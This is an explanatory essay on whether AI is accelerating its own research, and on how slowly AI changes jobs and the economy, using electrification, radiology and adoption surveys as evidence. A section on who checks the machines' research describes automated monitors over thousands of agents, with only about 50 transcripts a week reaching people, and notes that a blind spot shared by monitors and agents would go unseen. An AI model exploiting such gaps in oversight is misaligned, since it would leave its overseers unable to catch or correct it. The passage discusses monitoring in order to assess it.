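This is a good argument about jobs, but it applies much less to control, since the AI companies and governments in AI 2027 would not need to wait for hospitals to reorganise. It also depends on AI being unable to greatly speed up the later stages, for instance by designing the products and rewriting an organisation's software itself.

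### The feedback loop in a simple model

Let A stand for AI capability and S for research effort. A simple model of progress is

growth rate of A = S^a / A^b

The exponent a measures how much extra research effort helps. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes once researchers have found the easier improvements. While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, S could rise in proportion to A, so that a system twice as capable does twice as much research. Replacing S with A gives

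growth rate of A = A^(a − b)

Growth now speeds up only if a is greater than b. Suppose b is 1. If a is 1.2, the growth rate rises by 15% (a factor of 2^0.2) every time capability doubles, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If a is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take just under six years when a is 1.2 and about twenty years when a is 0.8. In the faster case the formula gives infinite capability before the end of the eighth year, so something it leaves out would have to slow growth before then. In the slower case progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation is not enough to produce runaway growth.

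Nine economists developed a fuller version, led by Tom Cunningham of METR. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate a model's capability from the efficiency of its algorithms, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model does more research, and the research yields better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

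(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1

The first factor corresponds to a/b in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research had both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, using Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The second factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

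The economists estimate, from what AI engineers report about their own work, that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This makes the product of the three factors about 0.6, so the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration. The economists stress that the calculation is very rough and that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

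### Experiments, chips and low-hanging fruit

The simple formula covers only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also need computing power to train models and find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

Suppose experiments take half the time of a project and AI makes everything else instant. The project finishes twice as fast, and further improvements in the AI's coding won't shorten it. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

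A better researcher might get round the limit by choosing experiments more wisely, so that fewer of them fail. A company with better models also earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this second feedback loop is already under way. They report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. This is a serious gap, because the answer largely determines whether clever machines alone could speed up progress for long.

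AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress might then surge for a year and slow again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot fills many baskets at first, so its early harvest is a poor guide to how many apples it will pick later.

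Even a lasting acceleration could be limited to work that is easy to check. A computer can test in minutes whether a training program is faster, so AI might become much better at improving such programs, and at mathematics and code, without improving nearly as fast at running a school. The economists think these gains could eventually spill over into work that is harder to check. Until then, progress could accelerate inside the laboratories alongside the slow change that Narayanan expects outside them.

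### How much of the research machines do

The most detailed measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work measured had reached AL5.

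To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the rating, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Using Claude to grade Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, but the steep rise would still be real if the ratings were too high in both months.

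The share of tasks Claude does doesn't show how much faster research goes. If the 26% were 26% of working time and Claude did that work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that planners should revise forecasts of slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's figures, its own research was about halfway to that threshold, though other companies may be further behind.

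OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human researchers, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for colleagues because the agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting.

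The same figures show that these agents still depend on people. Over the previous six months, somebody had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI also tests its models on a set of research tasks, such as finding faults in research systems and running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the score is neither a plain success rate nor a measure of how close a model is to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July on real tasks that its own researchers gave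 to agents, though an AI classifier judged the results.

### Outside tests

In one outside test, AI did worse at research than the companies' figures might suggest. METR had six models try to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Volunteers had already made it 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% had taken them about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The models could each spend up to $10,000 but made only small contributions, The Decoder reported. The test was hard because the models started from the record of March 2026, when the easy improvements were already gone.

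A few systems have improved themselves on a small scale. AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improvements to itself, which also helped on tasks it had not seen before. According to 虎嗅网, nobody has shown that the improved versions were better at making the next improvement, which self-sustaining acceleration would require. Peter Bentley of University College London says in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build a system that does research on its own, develops its own hardware and tests the results in the real world.

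### Has progress itself sped up?

A company could automate most of its research tasks and still progress no faster than before if the remaining tasks limited its pace. The more direct test is whether models are improving faster than they used to.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers,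 according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That is below two, but no estimate of this kind is accurate to 0.03.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It plotted the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, against time. From October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the true figure was between 1.3 and 3.

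METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits that guess. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Such impressions deserve little weight, and METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey. If staff really were 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, something other than their own work must have been limiting research.

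The philosopher Toby Ord raised the best objection to the benchmark evidence. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Ord calculates that, without this jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Zvi replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump is hard to believe because the unreleased models' scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding, but checking part of it against public data convinced him.

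Readers can't check the rest because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks, none of which METR thought likely to stop the acceleration within a year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable worry, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons for secrecy, as he acknowledged.

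At the start of November, the company warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that within weeks it said in a later filing that it had done so.

METR's finding is consistent with the economists' calculation. In the simple model, any increase in research effort speeds up progress for a time, even if b is larger than a. AI could have doubled the speed of research once, after which progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the rate of progress would keep rising without a matching rise in staff or chips. METR thinks the rate may already be increasing, but one year at one company is too little evidence to distinguish a one-time increase from a continuing one.

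The benchmarks also cover mainly tasks that are easy to mark, so they may overstate AI's progress on messier work. They can understate progress too. METR notes that mathematics scores had not begun rising much faster even as AI solved famous open problems.

### The forecasts, and how AI 2027 is doing

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that AI 2027 had made for 2025. Progress on the quantitative predictions had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that speed, the events that AI 2027 placed in 2027 would come a year or more late.

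METR's report changed that assessment for the most important prediction, the speed of AI research. According to Rodriguez, a speed-up of this size does not occur in the scenario until early 2027, so Anthropic may have been a few months ahead of it. This comparison concerns one number at one company, whereas the earlier grade averages many predictions about a single year. So far, AI 2027 has predicted the speed of AI research well and other measures less well. Its claims about what happens after machines take over the research are still untested.

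Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others noted in a paper published the same month that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Clark had written in *Import AI 458* (2026) that a system able to develop its own successor would "utterly transform the economy". Narayanan's four stages are meant to answer that claim.

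Forecasts became more dramatic after METR's report. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong and moved his forecast towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

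Their surprise is informative because Greenblatt was not considered a sceptic and had still guessed too low. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had likewise concluded that the gains in researchers' productivity were probably too small for a large acceleration. But an extrapolation that assumes compounding can't show that compounding will happen, which is the point in dispute. At the end of November, with METR's results available, the AI Security Institute called the future speed uncertain and gave weight to reasons for a slowdown as well as for further acceleration.

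### Who checks the machines' research

As AI does more of the research, people can check a smaller part of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before an agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of monitoring, but machines now do nearly all of it. If the monitors shared a blind spot with the agents, people would have only about 50 transcripts a week in which to find it.

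In one week of July, Anthropic gave safety research only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. The company says this figure understates its effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training does. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

OpenAI's records also describe an attempt to slow down. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. But researchers used the idle chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

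## Electric power and the pace of economic change

Narayanan expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI, however fast laboratories improve it. His main historical example is American factories, which took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors. The economic historian Paul David (1990) made the episode famous by comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer, which then seemed to be doing little for productivity.

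### From one steam engine to a thousand motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983) explains the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*. The shafts turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Workers spent much of their time tightening belts and filling thousands of small oilers. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, which let fires spread.

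Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first, owners just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

In the 1890s some companies began to divide their machines into groups. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, each turning a fairly short shaft, so managers could stop one department without stopping the others. Arrangements like this typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up at most about 3% of a product's cost, so even a 25% cut lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

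The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, so parts moved straight from one operation to the next. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Those reports came from manufacturers who were pleased with their motors, so the average gain was probably smaller. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

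| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

The first two figures come from Devine and the last two from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. David and Wright blame the delay mainly on old factories that still worked. To get the full benefit of electricity, an owner had to scrap a serviceable building along with its engine, and that seldom paid. Power was also expensive until large regional utilities brought the price down from about the middle of the First World War. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave companies the chance to build new plants designed around motors.

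When the gains came, they were very fast. For about thirty years, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the figure was more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Rising wages also contributed to the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to general prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. David and Wright describe electrification and the change in the labour market as largely separate developments that happened to coincide, so nobody can say how large or sudden the surge would have been with electricity alone.

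Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the four decades of delay as evidence. But someone in 1909 who judged electricity by its modest results over the previous 25 years would have badly underestimated what it would do in the next 20.

### What slows AI down

In a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan listed obstacles at each stage between a new method and its economic effects. Researchers tend to pursue the same ideas and neglect others, which slows invention. Developers then struggle to turn a model that usually works into a product that customers can rely on.

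Products also have to improve through use. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the small example of Waymo's driverless cars, which crowded into a parking lot at night and began honking at one another. This fault showed up only once the cars were in service. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of games against itself, but a car company has to find its mistakes on real streets without hurting anyone.

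Users are slow to learn too. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Reorganisation and changes in the law come last and are the hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious.

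They also suspect that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job, because earlier software has already made many of the easy improvements. In competitive fields, the gains from faster work may cancel out. If AI lets one law firm write twice as many motions, the other side can use AI to write twice as many replies, and neither client is better off.

Some of these obstacles are more durable than others. Engineers can reduce a model's unreliability, but a rule that a doctor must sign a prescription stays in force until a legislature changes it, however good the model becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better design cannot remove the limits on AI therefore applies much more to the later stages than to the earlier ones.

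### Can AI clear its own path?

To switch to electric power, a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, lay wires and perhaps put up a new building. AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already have, and people can use it by typing or speaking. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for its rapid adoption. In the United States, electricity reached farms more than thirty years after it reached cities, and the personal computer took twenty years to spread from its first mass-market buyers to most homes.

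Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deliver a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this has sped up diffusion only slightly, because access was just one step among many, and has mainly changed how adoption feels. People used to hear about a technology years before they could afford it, whereas now they have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature.

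A more serious objection is that AI might do the adapting itself. A motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can read a company's procedures, write software that connects old systems to new ones, and explain the result to the staff. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could work out how to use a new technology, as skilled workers have done in the past. Sumner's agents did something similar when they moved Bun to another programming language.

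The same Anthropic researchers found, though, that complex uses of AI require the right background information, and some firms may first have to spend heavily on modernising their data and reorganising. An agent can tidy up badly kept files, but it can't recover the reason for a decision that nobody wrote down or make two rival departments share their records.

Another possibility is that old organisations never adapt and new ones replace them. The political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested to Narayanan in a 2026 interview that companies built around AI from the start could have a completely different structure. The history of electricity supports him, since much of the gain came from new plants. Second Thoughts adds that such companies might simply disregard rules that hold others back, as Uber did with taxi laws. New organisations could replace old ones quickly in marketing or software,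 but this is much less likely for courts, public schools and hospitals, which have few competitors or need a licence to open.

In a survey described by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median estimates were that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. A machine better at every task would also be better at reorganising companies, so a 69-year delay makes sense only if people choose to keep much of the work. The researchers may not have thought it through, because changes in wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. Their median estimate for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

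### Radiology and the forecast that failed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. According to the fuller quotation in Inside Story, he then allowed that it might take ten, but that deadline has now passed too.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026), and the country has a serious shortage of them. The profession grew even though its work looked easy to automate: the images are digital, much of the work is pattern recognition, and researchers can compare a program's answer with a confirmed diagnosis. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t* reports an official projection that employment in the field will grow by 5%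 between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Hospitals have also kept training new radiologists. In 2026 they offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology and filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4% the year before, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). That drop is too small to show that students are turning away from the field. Synthesis Health sells to radiologists, so it has an interest in how people see the profession.

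Growing demand is one explanation for why radiologists' jobs survived. The population is ageing and doctors order more scans, so hospitals could need more radiologists even if each one worked faster. But demand doesn't explain why hospitals still want a person to read the scans.

Experts disagree about that second question. Narayanan says the growth does not seem to depend on any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton made the prediction, thinks the machines are still not good enough. He writes that AI has done well where there are plenty of clean, well-labelled images, but that those cases are a minority. Somebody also has to know what to look for and choose the right program, because no single program can detect every kind of problem in every kind of image.

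If Narayanan is right, radiology is a profession that survived machines as good as its members, and others might do the same. But if Gans is right, the machines never met the standard Hinton set, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. A program that could read every kind of scan unaided would allow a much better test. Hospitals might then still employ as many radiologists to talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, or they might need far fewer.

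Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. This clarification makes his technical forecast more reasonable, but his advice was still bad, because the present shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools had followed it.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

AI has spread faster than any earlier technology by one measure, but has hardly begun to spread by another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023.

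The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Assuming that AI makes people about a quarter more productive during the hours they use it, they estimated that it could raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

Both sets of figures can be true of the same workplace. If 40 of a company's 100 employees each use a chatbot for one hour of a 40-hour week, 40% of the staff are users, but AI assists with only 40 of the 4,000 hours worked, or 1%. If those hours become a quarter more productive, the company's output rises by 0.25%. A survey of businesses would count the company as one full adopter, though its accountants might notice no difference.

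Surveys of firms give lower figures than surveys of people, partly because most firms are small and a restaurant with six employees counts as much as a bank with 60,000. An employee may also use a chatbot without the owner's knowledge. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, discusses the Census Bureau's regular survey, in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey question stayed the same, so a change in wording cannot explain the increase. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in under five years.

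McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster change among large companies. 40% of those with more than $1 billion in revenue were extending AI agents across their business, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies that had only just introduced agents may not have had time to profit from them. Competition could also have led companies to pass some of the savings on to customers, in which case profit would understate the benefits of AI.

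Comparisons with past technologies also depend on what is measured. Bick and his colleagues found that generative AI had reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer had reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and their owners may have used them for many more hours, so AI might be spreading more slowly. The critique *AI is not normal technology* calls such comparisons "somewhat twisted". Hours are the better guide to present economic effects, but the low price of chatbots also matters because people can find a use for AI before paying much for it.

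AI use also differs widely between countries. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of the use of Anthropic's Claude with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel's share of use was seven times its share of population, while India's was about a quarter and Nigeria's a fifth. The data cover only one company's product, but they fit the usual pattern in which rich places adopt a technology first.

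### The missing beginners

Total employment has not collapsed. Narayanan told Mounk that even in programming, where AI has gone furthest, the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University study records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. Their first paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that young workers had lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations had not. An August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

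The gap could have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists tried to separate these causes by comparing workers within the same company and by repeating the analysis without technology firms, and the gap remained.

Those checks make it harder to blame only the technology industry or a few struggling employers. They don't rule out cost-cutting, because a company that needs to save money often stops recruiting beginners before it dismisses experienced staff, and it may do so most in the jobs that had grown fastest. Some employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace beginners soon, whether or not it could already do the work. AI would then have caused the job losses even if it had not taken over the work.

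As in Weinberg's computerised offices, the loss falls mainly on people whom employers never hire, and national employment can keep growing all the while.

Appel and colleagues report that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. This may be because models became able to do more, which would put the workers who used to do those tasks in greater danger. It may instead be because people learned how to delegate, in which case the workers who learned fastest could become more valuable. Automation accounted for 77% of uses by businesses that build Claude into their own software, compared with about half among users of the chatbot.

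### Acemoglu's small number

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, the same measure that grew by more than 5% a year in American factories in the 1920s. His calculation multiplies two numbers:

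productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from earlier research, which suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. Together, these figures give 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments available to him, AI reduced labour costs by about 27% on average. Since labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of a task, the total saving per task was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a saving of 0.66% across all tasks. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the experiments had tested fairly easy tasks.

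Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used much the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68. That median for a single year is about as large as Acemoglu's estimate for a decade. Hardly anyone disputes the multiplication in the formula, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the numbers that go into it.

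Some of Acemoglu's numbers are now old. The 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments tested early chatbots rather than agents that work alone for hours. If companies found AI profitable for half of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, and the saving doubled to 28.8%, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.288, or about 2.9% over ten years. That is more than four times Acemoglu's figure but still less than 0.3% a year, far below the growth of the 1920s. For the formula to produce a transformation, AI would have to affect a much larger share of all tasks.

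The other criticism is that the formula includes only cheaper ways of doing existing work and leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which Acemoglu doubted would matter much within ten years. A factory owner who counted only the coal saved by an electric motor would have made the same kind of omission. Recent results in mathematics and the faster pace of AI research make this omission more serious than it seemed in 2024, although few of those results have affected the economy yet.

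The estimate by Bick and his colleagues allows a rough check of Acemoglu's forecast. If labour makes up a little over half of costs, their gain in labour productivity corresponds to a rise of about 0.07% to 0.47% in total factor productivity. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, AI might therefore already have delivered between a tenth and seven tenths of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the range is wide, and workers who save an hour do not always use it to produce more. In programming, Demirer and his colleagues found that a large increase in activity led to a much smaller increase in finished software. Acemoglu's figure now looks more likely to be too low than too high, but nothing so far has proved it wrong.

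### What slow effects can and cannot settle

New evidence favours one view over another only if the two views gave it different odds. In the language of probability,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AI is transformative) / (chance of the evidence if AI is normal)

If both sides would have given a 90% chance to small effects on jobs and output by the end of 2026, the ratio of their probabilities is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and seeing small effects should not change anyone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small effects at this stage. So do most supporters of the transformative view, who think the large changes will begin only when AI can do nearly all of a job, or most of AI research. The forum copy of *AI is not normal technology* points out that a transformation could be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

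The evidence counts against people who predicted large effects by now. Hinton's advice about radiologists is one example. Mounk recalls a now-famous technologist who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. The evidence also counts against anyone who dismissed AI as a toy that workers would soon abandon.

Forecasters can be right about how AI will develop and still be wrong about its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

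A better test would be how long each organisation takes to reorganise. If the main obstacles are laws, habits and internal politics, a hospital that starts using AI in 2028 with a much better model should take about as long as one that started in 2025. If AI can do much of the adapting itself, the time should fall as models improve, even in places that were slow to change before. Counting users does not measure this, so economists would have to follow individual hospitals, banks and town councils from the day they start using AI until their staff, budgets and procedures have changed.

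## Which skills change society when machines acquire them

A hospital or bank has little reason to reorganise around a machine unless the machine's skill matters to its work. The size of the machine's lead over people is a poor guide to whether that happens, since calculators have the largest lead and soon became routine. Five other differences between the cases explain it better.

| Skill | Can a computer check the result? | Do people value taking part or the result? | How much other work depends on it? | Does the same system do other things? | Does the output improve the machine? |
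|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | The result | A great deal | No | Only through the engineers who use it |
| Chess | Yes | Mainly taking part | Almost none | No | Yes, but only at chess |
| Mathematics | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Both | Some, often after a long delay | Yes | Somewhat |
| Language | Seldom | Mainly the result | Almost all office work | Yes | Somewhat |
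| Coding | Largely, through tests | The result | Work in nearly every institution | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Partly, through experiments | The result | Little directly, but it affects everything AI does | Yes | Yes |

These entries are judgements, and no single column separates the skills that change society from those that don't.

### Whether a computer can check the result

Automatic checking mainly explains how fast machines improve at a skill. Chess engines, theorem provers and coding agents all learned from enormous numbers of attempts that a computer could score. But chess, whose results are the easiest to check, had the least effect outside its own field. Machine translation changed translators' working lives even though no computer can reliably tell a good translation from a bad one.

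How easily a machine's work can be checked also affects how readily people give up authority to it. Anicker points out that anyone who doubts a chess engine can play against it and lose. Journalists and poets have no such decisive test, so they can stress what the machine does badly or redefine good work to make the human contribution central. He expects this to delay machines in such fields, and perhaps to keep them from ever fully dominating poetry and other high art. It may protect experts' standing better than their income, though, because a publisher can agree that a human translator writes better and still buy the cheaper machine translation.

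In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to represent the complex work of a profession. If so, machines will improve fastest at the tasks that matter least to experts. This fits law fairly well but programming less well, because working code is a large part of what a programmer's customers pay for.

### Taking part or getting the result

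People still play and watch chess because they care about the players. Anicker thinks this is the main reason machines did not replace human players, and he warns against expecting the same elsewhere. Patients want a radiologist's diagnosis to be right and don't care about watching someone reach it. In medicine or science, he writes, people would be much less willing to "let humans play" if the results were worse.

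Anicker traces the difference to how much of a mind people need to see in the performer. Spectators identify with a human player because the player cares about winning. They will say that an engine "wants" to win, but they don't believe that winning matters to it. Anicker calls seeing a performer as someone who cares a rich intentional interpretation, and suggests that it is also essential to art, sport, religion, friendship and love. Machines could become better at these practices without displacing people, but where people mainly value the output, there is much less reason to keep humans in the main role.

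Many jobs fall on both sides of Anicker's distinction. Parents want a teacher who gets their child to read and who is fond of the child. Mathematicians disagree about whether the purpose of their subject is to have theorems or to understand them. A reader may not care who wrote a thriller but care very much who wrote a memoir. The distinction therefore works better for parts of an activity than for whole professions. It also doesn't settle who gets paid, since people can love taking part in something that nobody will pay them to do.

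### What stays scarce when machines make almost everything

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that this human element could support a large part of the economy. Google DeepMind had just appointed him its "Director of AGI Economics", according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any work a person can.

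Imas begins with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much. They spent their extra income on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied those things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

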